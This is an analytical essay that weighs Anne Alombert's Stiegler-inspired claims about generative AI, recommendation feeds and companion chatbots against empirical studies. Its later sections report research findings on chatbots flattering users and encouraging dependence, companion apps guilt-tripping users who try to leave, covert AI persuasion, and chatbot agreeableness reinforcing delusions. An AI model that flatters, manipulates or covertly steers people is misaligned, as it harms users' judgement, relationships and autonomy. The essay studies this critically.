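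Alombert's case is weaker for speaking than for writing, because people practise speaking every day in conversations that they can't easily delegate. Her evidence is that scientists who write with ChatGPT use words typical of its output more often, and she concludes from this that everyone will end up writing, speaking and thinking like it. But people can pick up words from ChatGPT without losing the ability to speak.

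She has also argued that the damage extends to thought in general. According to the abstract in PhilArchive's *Philosophy Today* listing, her 2024 article *From Digital Automation to Noetic Proletarianization* ("noetic" means concerning the mind) first argues that the computational paradigm behind digital devices has problematic epistemological foundations, and then analyses generative AI. In a passage that Moore quotes, she adds that general distrust may eliminate "the very possibility of reading and receiving" texts or images. That would not be proletarianization as Stiegler defines it, because a reader who believes nothing still knows how to read, and no machine has taken over that ability.

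### The MIT experiment

Alombert relies mainly on one experiment for the third premise. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) asked 54 people from universities in the Boston area to write short essays on questions from the SAT, an American college entrance test. One group of 18 used ChatGPT, another used a search engine, and the third used no tool. Participants stayed in the same group for three sessions and had twenty minutes for each essay, while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brains' electrical activity (an electroencephalogram, or EEG). Eighteen people returned for a fourth session, in which the nine who had used ChatGPT wrote without it and the nine who had written without a tool used ChatGPT.

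The researchers estimated from the EEG how strongly activity in different brain regions was connected. The connections were strongest in people who wrote unaided, weaker in those who used the search engine and weakest in those who used ChatGPT. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users could not correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just handed in, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups. The gap narrowed in the next session, when participants could expect the question. In the fourth session, 7 of the 9 former ChatGPT users failed to quote correctly, compared with 1 of the 9 who had switched to ChatGPT.

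The recall result supports Alombert's second premise, since people tend to remember sentences they have worked out for themselves. The EEG result is less informative than it looks, because one would expect less brain activity of this kind in someone doing less of the task.

The case for a lasting effect therefore depends on the fourth session, which compares groups with unequal practice. The former ChatGPT users were writing unaided for the first time in the experiment, while the unaided group had done so three times. The former users' connectivity was lower than the unaided group's in its third session, but did not drop back to that group's starting level. This result is equally compatible with a lasting effect of ChatGPT and with a lack of practice that a few more essays would remedy. It also comes from nine people, who were writing on topics they had already covered.

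In July 2025, Alombert said that the study showed "brain atrophy" and that a return to normal brain activity becomes very difficult. She took the wording from a summary in the French online journal *Le Grand Continent*, not from the paper. Atrophy is the wasting away of tissue, which an EEG does not measure. The researchers have asked people not to describe their findings in terms of brain damage.

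In her 2026 discussion with colleagues, Alombert dropped the word "atrophy" and conceded that the study was perhaps not representative, but she still maintained that people used to ChatGPT had much more difficulty writing by themselves. The concession is welcome, but a representative sample would not fix the more important weakness, which is that the fourth session compared a first unaided attempt with a third one.

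One result does fit Alombert's condition that learning come first. The nine people who had written unaided before they used ChatGPT showed widespread brain activity while using it, and nearly all could quote their essays afterwards, though they too were returning to old topics.

### Performance without the tool

Moore, who worked with Stiegler, doubts that Stiegler's later books offer enough empirical evidence for their catastrophic claims. Other researchers have begun to provide empirical evidence about generative AI. *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple* (Education Week, November 2026) reports on a Stanford review of 1,686 papers, only 52 of which could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, though neither use helped consistently.

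A large experiment in Turkish secondary schools shows that a chatbot's effect on learning depends heavily on its design. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied nearly a thousand pupils practising mathematics. Some used an ordinary chatbot, some used a version that gave hints without the answer, and some had no chatbot. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48 per cent and the hinting version by 127 per cent. In a later exam without chatbots, pupils who had used the ordinary one scored 17 per cent lower than those who had never had one, while the hinting version largely removed this harm.

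Adults show a similar pattern. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, against 67 per cent for those who wrote the code by hand. Programmers who asked the assistant for explanations did better than those who only had it produce code.

The experiment closest to Alombert's subject had the opposite result. Lira and colleagues (2025), in *Learning not cheating*, had people practise writing cover letters. Those who practised with an AI tool later wrote better letters without it than people who had practised alone, despite having put in less effort. Seeing an AI-written letter helped about as much, so they probably learned from a good example. But cover letters are conventional, and copying a good model may help less when writing an essay to develop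 a new idea.

These three experiments studied people who were still learning, so they cannot show that anyone lost a skill they had already mastered. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) came closer to showing this by following experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4 per cent of patients in the three months before AI was introduced and 22.4 per cent in the three months after. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so a change in patients or workload may explain part of the drop. But these doctors already had knowledge in Stiegler's sense, and they may have begun to lose it within months.

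To call this proletarianization, one would also need to know whether the doctors could recover the skill. Having them examine patients unaided for a few weeks, and counting the growths they found, would help to answer that. The same question applies to Alombert's writers. People who stop formulating their thoughts plausibly get worse at it, and chatbots that produce finished text plausibly speed this up, but the evidence does not show that the loss is permanent.

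### Does automated content drown the rest?

Alombert uses the word *bêtise* (stupidity) for both these lost abilities and a collective loss of meaning. Stiegler had already used the idea of artificial stupidity, which Moore cites from a 2018 book. The title of Alombert's 2023 article *Panser la bêtise artificielle* plays on *penser* (to think) and *panser* (to dress a wound), a pun she also takes from Stiegler. Her book *De la bêtise artificielle* (2025) opens with a quotation from the philosopher Gilles Deleuze, who observed that people are overrun with words and images, and that stupidity is never mute or blind. On this view, stupidity means having too much to say, and Alombert has feared since 2022 that generated texts and images would drown out whatever is pertinent or singular.

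Music is a good test of this because a streaming service can count both uploads and plays. Deezer (October 2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, reports that it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. These tracks account for only 1 to 3 per cent of streams. In 2025, up to 85 per cent of those streams were fraudulent, typically from bots that play tracks to collect royalties. If that rate still held, genuine listening to AI tracks would be less than half of one per cent of all streams.

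Many AI-generated tracks are uploaded to Deezer, but they have not drowned out the other music people listen to, partly because Deezer labels them and keeps them out of its recommendations. Alombert predicted the opposite, that music platforms would recommend automated content on a large scale to avoid paying musicians. The figures do not show what would happen on a platform that did this, and they exclude tracks that musicians made partly with AI. They do suggest that whether automated content drowns out other music depends more on how a platform ranks its content than on how much content exists.

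Science is more vulnerable than music because conference organisers have to get every submission reviewed, while listeners can ignore a million songs. Alombert describes a machine learning conference in 2026 that received so many papers, many of them AI-generated, that its organisers turned to AI for the reviews. Some researchers received reviews that quoted sentences they had never written. Her fear is well founded about science, because qualified readers' attention is scarce and each weak paper uses some of it.

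### Models trained on their own output

Alombert expects generated text to degrade the models as well. She cites *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, a 2024 *Nature* paper by Shumailov and colleagues. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, trained the next model on the first one's output, and repeated the process. Rare content disappeared first, and later generations produced repetitive nonsense. By the ninth generation, one prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

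In the harshest version of the experiment, the researchers trained each generation of the model only on the previous generation's output. When they kept a tenth of the original data in every round, the model degraded much less. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, then studied what happens when developers add generated data to the old data instead of replacing the old data.

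For a simple statistical model (linear regression), they could calculate the answer. If the first model's error is 1 and each generation replaces the data, every round adds a fresh error of the same size, so the total after n rounds is n. If the data accumulate, the nth batch makes up 1/n of the pool, so its random deviation shrinks by a factor of n. Because the error is a squared quantity, the batch's contribution to it shrinks by a factor of n². The total is then 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... + 1/n², which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After a hundred rounds, the error is 100 if the data are replaced and below 1.64 if they accumulate. Their experiments with language models and image generators showed the same contrast.

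Keeping the old data does not remove every problem, since *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob et al., 2024) showed that even a small fixed share of poor synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. The remedy is to select which synthetic data to train on. AlphaGo Zero could improve by training on its own games because the rules of Go determine who won, and a proof checker can likewise filter generated mathematics. No comparable test exists for a novel or a philosophical essay, so Alombert's worry is strongest in the fields she cares about most.

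Lemoine compares the supply of data to soil that has been farmed until it is no longer fertile. Alombert agrees entirely, and says that companies will soon exhaust the cultural resources they take. But unlike harvesting a crop, copying a text doesn't use it up, so developers can train on the same archive again. New writing could run short, however, if fewer people can earn a living from it or if, as she fears, fewer know how to do it. Developers can use an archive from 2020 to preserve a model's command of French, but not to teach it about an election in 2030.

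## Psychopower over attention and attachment

Psychopower is Stiegler's term for the industrial capture and steering of attention. Unlike an archive of texts, attention is used up, because an hour spent on one video can't be spent on anything else. Stiegler set out the concept in *Taking Care of Youth and the Generations* (2008), arguing that psychopower had largely replaced biopower, Michel Foucault's term for the power that modern states exercise over the bodies and health of whole populations. A vaccination campaign is an example of biopower, while an advertisement for sweets between two cartoons is an example of psychopower, because a company pays for it to bring about a later purchase and it works only if a child is watching.

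Television was Stiegler's main case. In 2004 Patrick Le Lay, who ran the French channel TF1, said that his job was to sell available brain time to Coca-Cola. Alombert (2024) explains in *Panser les écrans et les esprits* that Stiegler thought channels funded by advertising turn viewers' attention towards goods, which stimulates their drives and gradually breaks up their desires. In these terms, borrowed from Freud, a drive seeks immediate satisfaction from whatever is at hand, whereas a desire attaches to one particular object and can wait.

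By 2015 Stiegler was describing a further stage, neuropower, in which algorithms trigger automatic brain responses faster than people can reflect. Whereas the television channel TF1 sent everyone the same film at the same hour, a social network records how each person reacts to one item and uses the reaction to choose the next. It repeats this every few seconds, so it makes its prediction before the person has formed an expectation of their own. Han adds that Alombert connects neuropower with nudge theory, which holds that if people choose badly, someone should arrange their surroundings so that they choose better.

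The prefix "neuro" adds little to the argument, because everything people do involves the brain, and the company measures pauses and clicks, not neural activity. The new element is the rapid feedback between one person's behaviour and what that person sees next.

### How a feed holds its users

Alombert applies these ideas to the recommendation algorithms of commercial social networks. She begins with interface design and B. J. Fogg's research on how computers can persuade people. The crudest forms of persuasive design are dark patterns, interfaces that trick users. For example, a window asking for consent to data collection may have a bright button for accepting and a barely visible one for refusing.

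Aza Raskin, an American interface designer, created infinite scrolling, which loads new content as the user's thumb moves over the screen. On older web pages, a reader who reached the bottom had to click to go on, which gave them an opportunity to stop. With infinite scrolling, the user continues by default and has to decide to stop.

Companies also record what people do while they scroll. Alombert cites a 2022 test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, whose investigators opened TikTok accounts as 13-year-old girls and paused for a few seconds on posts about body image and mental health. About two minutes later, TikTok was recommending videos related to suicide. This is her best example of neuropower, because people barely choose to pause, and a frightened child may pause for as long as an interested one. The test shows how the algorithm responds to a pause, but it did not examine what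 real children go on to do.

Alombert draws on the distinction between deep and hyper attention that the literary scholar Katherine Hayles made in 2007. Deep attention stays on one object, such as a novel, for a long time. Hyper attention moves quickly between several tasks and needs frequent stimulation. Hayles associated deep attention with print and hyper attention with digital media, and she thought hyper attention had advantages in situations that change fast. Alombert accepts that hyper attention is not harmful in itself but fears that it encourages attention disorders. She cites figures from March 2025 showing that viewers spent an average of 6.9 seconds on TikTok videos lasting thirty seconds to a minute. But someone who skips a dull video may still read a novel that evening, so researchers would have to test people's concentration away from the phone to show that they are losing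 the capacity for deep attention.

### Likes and borrowed desires

Visible counts of likes and followers turn other people's attention into a score. Alombert argues that everyone then wants a high score, very few can have one, and the rest make up for their disappointment by following someone already famous. She writes that 89 per cent of YouTube videos have no views, but this figure is far too high. When McGrady and colleagues drew a random sample for *Dialing for Videos* (2023), only about one video in twenty had none. The inequality she describes is real, though, since half the videos had around forty views or fewer and a small fraction attracted nearly all the viewing.

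She then follows the researcher Geoff Shullenberger, who argues that groups on these platforms form less around a common project than around a common enemy. He takes this from the anthropologist René Girard, who held that people learn what to want by imitating one another, as when a man wants a certain car because his neighbour has it. People who imitate each other want the same things, become rivals, and may make peace by turning on a scapegoat. Girard taught at Stanford, and according to Alombert, the investor Peter Thiel put money into Facebook because of this theory.

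Alombert sees the same principle in algorithms that recommend what people with similar tastes have liked. The comparison is loose, because Girard's imitator can see the neighbour and the car. Someone who gets a recommendation rarely knows whose behaviour produced it, and so has nobody to envy. A visible count of likes is closer to what Girard described.

Stiegler disagreed with Girard, holding that desire always has a singular object, one that the person did not expect and cannot compare with anything else. Alombert sides with Stiegler and doubts that imitation produced by algorithms is desire, because recommendations fitted to past behaviour exclude the unexpected. The dispute is partly about what the word "desire" means. Someone may first listen to a Schubert song because a friend loves it, as Girard would explain, and ten years later love it as nobody else does, which is the desire Stiegler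 describes.

It is easier to test whether visible counts make people imitate one another. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) let about 14,000 people choose among 48 unknown songs. Some participants saw how often others had downloaded each song, and these counts made popular songs more popular, as Alombert would expect. But the researchers had split these participants into eight separate groups, which did not all favour the same songs. Imitation therefore made choices within a group more alike but made it harder to predict which songs would become most popular, whereas Alombert tends to treat conformity and predictability as the same thing.

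### From attention to attachment

In their 2026 discussion, Alombert and colleagues turn from feeds to chatbots. Alombert stresses the continuity between the two, since both make predictions from masses of data and belong to companies that want users to stay. But people return to a chatbot because it seems to be someone they can talk to, and she calls the resulting business an economy of attachment.

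In Alombert's account, attachment to a chatbot starts with the pronoun "I". Speakers use it to refer to themselves, so a system that uses it appears to have a self, even in the sentence "I am not a human". Users already tend to treat objects as people, and they begin to confide in the chatbot about their health, love lives and political opinions. It replies at once, at any hour, and requires no patience or effort. Other people sometimes disagree, misunderstand or don't feel like listening, so getting on with them takes social skill. Alombert thinks people develop through this friction, so someone who avoids it stops developing and may also lose the skill, a loss she calls social proletarianization.

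People were already treating programs as persons in the 1960s. *Conversaciones con máquinas* (Ceballos, 2026) presents the opening of an article on chatbots that Alombert published in *Le Monde diplomatique* in October 2026. The opening describes ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1966 as a parody of a psychotherapist. ELIZA mostly rephrased users' statements as questions. Weizenbaum was astonished that such short exchanges could induce delusional thinking in normal people.

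Good evidence supports the claim that chatbots agree too readily. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that eleven models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. In their experiments, participants who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering chatbot became surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Participants also trusted the flattering chatbot more than a less flattering one. Since the researchers could produce the less flattering version, developers can change how readily chatbots agree, and excessive agreement is not inherent in generating language.

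### Narcissus and the teddy bear

Alombert compares the user who falls in love with a chatbot to Narcissus, who took his reflection for another person. The comparison suits ELIZA, which returned the user's own words, better than it suits a language model, which draws on what millions of other people have written. It also conflicts with her argument that models erase what is singular by producing averages, since a text cannot be both the average of everyone's writing and a reflection of one reader. She could answer that the words come from other people but are adapted to the user's opinions, and the findings on flattery support this.

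Ovid's version of the Narcissus myth supports Alombert's argument more than she indicates. His Narcissus wastes away even after he realizes that he is looking at himself, and people who know that a chatbot is a program may be no better protected.

Alombert draws on Pierre Legendre, a legal historian and psychoanalyst influenced by Jacques Lacan, to explain why recognizing a reflection matters. A child who recognizes its image in a mirror discovers that the image both is and is not the child. According to Legendre, this division allows people to refer to themselves and to understand that they are not self-sufficient. They then need symbols, above all language, which can connect two speakers because they belong to neither. Alombert fears that chatbot users miss this step because they do not recognize the image as an image, and that a relation between customer and product replaces the connection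 through shared symbols. This is an interpretation, and she offers no observations of users to support it. Most adult users learned to speak and to recognize themselves long before they used a chatbot, so the worry applies mainly to small children.

Alombert makes a more testable claim by drawing on the psychoanalyst Donald Winnicott. He called a baby's teddy bear or blanket a transitional object because it helps the child cope with separation from its mother, and so form relationships with her and others. Alombert calls virtual companions "anti-transitional" because they are always present and return the user to a state of fusion in which nothing resists. She points out that the entrepreneur Eugenia Kuyda created Replika, a companion app whose company claims ten million customers, to imitate her best friend's replies after he died. Alombert takes this as a refusal to mourn.

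A teddy bear never argues or leaves either, so a lack of resistance cannot be what makes an object anti-transitional. The psychoanalytic article *Fear and Prompting* uses Winnicott's idea to support a more favourable view of AI, as neither wholly inside nor wholly outside the user. The more important difference is that children outgrow their teddy bears, and nobody loses money when they do. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found that popular companion apps responded to more than a third of users' goodbyes by trying to keep them, for instance by making them feel guilty. Alombert's term does fit an object that obstructs separation, though not every app in the study behaved this way.

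Han explains that the title of Alombert's 2023 book, *Schizophrénie numérique* ("Digital schizophrenia"), refers to a split in society's attitudes to AI, between enthusiasts and people who fear that it will destroy the world. Alombert sides with neither camp. The term does not refer to a mental illness caused by such products, though psychiatrists have a separate concern about psychosis. *Complaisance, mimétisme* (Cadot, 2026) reports three psychiatrists' account of how a chatbot's agreeableness, mimicry and personalization can turn a shaky idea into a certainty and reinforce a delusion.

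### Do companion chatbots make people lonelier?

In a Gallup study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 33 per cent had used AI as a companion and 68 per cent had asked it for advice, 404 Media reported in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (November 2026). Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness, though this may be because lonely people are more likely to try a chatbot. About 93 per cent of those surveyed had at least one strong friendship in person, so AI has not replaced friends for most young people.

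Controlled trials can separate cause from association, and their results depend on how long they last and what the chatbot is compared with. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas and colleagues (2025) found that talking to a companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a person, and more than watching YouTube. The benefit also appeared in a week-long version of the study.

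Longer trials are less encouraging. Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is a random human peer better than a highly supportive chatbot in reducing loneliness over time?*, had about 300 new university students exchange daily messages with a chatbot or another student, or keep a short journal. After two weeks, messaging another student had reduced loneliness, but messaging the chatbot had worked no better than journaling. Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied a model's relationship-seeking behaviour in trials with more than 3,500 people. Moderate levels of this behaviour produced the most attachment, but a month of use brought no measurable benefit to psychological or social health.

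*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) reports a four-week trial with 981 people. Those who used the chatbot most were lonelier and socialized less by the end. The researchers assigned the type of chatbot and conversation but not the amount of use, so this result, like the Gallup survey, cannot show whether heavier use was the cause. Because every participant had a chatbot, the trial also cannot show whether going without one would have been better.

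These trials give Alombert partial support. Companion chatbots can comfort people for an evening or a week, but over longer periods they look like a poor substitute for another person, even a stranger. None of the trials shows that users lose the ability to deal with people who disagree with them, which is her more serious claim. The word "attachment" may also be too strong. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of twelve studies which concludes that people form meaningful bonds with chatbots and robots, but that the research does not demonstrate true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

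### Covert persuasion

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, whereas a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. If psychopower steers people without their noticing, the covert chatbot should have had a larger effect.

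This counts against the idea that influence is strongest when it bypasses reflection, since the people who heard an open argument moved most. But the experiment is a limited test of Stiegler's ideas. A chatbot that waits for a subject to come up may have few chances to argue, while a feed chooses what people see all day, and Stiegler was concerned more with habits and desires than with opinions on one policy. For Alombert, who worries about people asking chatbots for political advice, the larger figure is the alarming one. It measures the effect of open persuasion, which rules against hidden manipulation would not prevent.

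### Changing the feed

Algorithmic pluralism would oblige commercial social networks to let outside organizations offer their own recommendation algorithms. A user could keep the same account and contacts but have a newspaper or an association rank the posts. This would separate the choice of content from the sale of advertising, though like counts and infinite scrolling could remain. Alombert helped develop the proposal at the Conseil national du numérique. She says that two French reports have recommended it, one from the États généraux de l'information, a national consultation on the news media, and one from a parliamentary inquiry into TikTok. Neither recommendation is legally binding. The social network Bluesky already lets its users choose feeds built by other people.

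In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi and colleagues (2025) showed that an outside algorithm can change how users feel about the opposing party. They did this without the cooperation of the social network X, using a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 volunteers. After ten days, these feelings had shifted by about two points on a hundred-point scale, and they became warmer when users saw less hostility.

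The right to configure would leave the company's algorithm in place but let users change its settings. They could switch off infinite scrolling, for example, so that they again have to decide whether to continue. European law partly provides for this right. The Digital Services Act bans dark patterns on online platforms, requires platforms to explain the main criteria behind their recommendations, and makes the largest ones offer a feed that does not use personal profiling. In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design, including its infinite scrolling, breached the Act.

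A right to configure is limited because many people never change a default setting. Even a forced change may achieve only part of what its supporters want. During the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues put some Facebook and Instagram users on a chronological feed (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, 2023). These users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes had not measurably changed after three months. The result supports Alombert's view that ranking captures attention more than it supports the idea that ranking controls what people think.

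Tournesol, which the mathematician Lê Nguyên Hoang directs, recommends videos that its contributors judge to be of public value. They evaluate videos by criteria such as clarity, reliability and the importance of the subject. Watching a video to the end does not count as approval, since people often look at things, such as a car crash, that they do not think everybody should see. Alombert expects such a system to favour more original and better-sourced content. Better sourcing seems likely, but originality is less certain, because a work that few people understand at first may get poor ratings as well as few clicks. Tournesol is already in use, but its contributors are volunteers and may not be representative of the public.

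### Taking away the "I"

Alombert proposes stopping chatbots from using the first person singular. She suggests treating "I" as a deceptive interface, so that lawmakers could extend the existing ban on dark patterns to cover it. The Common Reader's *Artificial Intimacy* quotes the psychologist Sherry Turkle making the same criticism, that whenever a program says "I", "it's a deception".

In *Désanthropomorphiser l'IA*, Guillaud (2026) compares Alombert's proposal with the views of designers. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist, also wants chatbots to behave like tools, such as a map application that gives a route without asking why the user is travelling. Amanda Askell, who works on the character of Anthropic's model Claude, disagrees. She argues that tools lack judgement and might not object to a dangerous request, just as a wrench can't object to what someone builds with it. This is a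 good reason to want a system that can refuse, but it can do so without using a first-person pronoun. Pharmacy software, for example, can block a dangerous combination of drugs with an impersonal warning.

The ban would act on the first step of Alombert's mechanism, but the evidence suggests it would have only a small effect. In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Cohn and colleagues (2024) showed 2,165 people answers from a system that called itself either "I" or "the system". Using "I" made the information seem more accurate and less risky in only one of the situations they tested. Adding a voice had a broader effect: the system seemed more human and its answers more accurate. These exchanges were brief, so "I" may matter more after months of conversation. A chatbot that avoids the pronoun could still flatter its users, remember their troubles and ask them not to leave.

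Legislators have preferred disclosure rules to limits on chatbots' use of the first person. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires operators to tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to remind minors of this at least every three hours. Alombert would object that the reminder comes too late once the system has said "I". A rule against replies that pressure users to stay when they say goodbye would address users' dependence more directly, and it would still be needed even if no chatbot used the first person.
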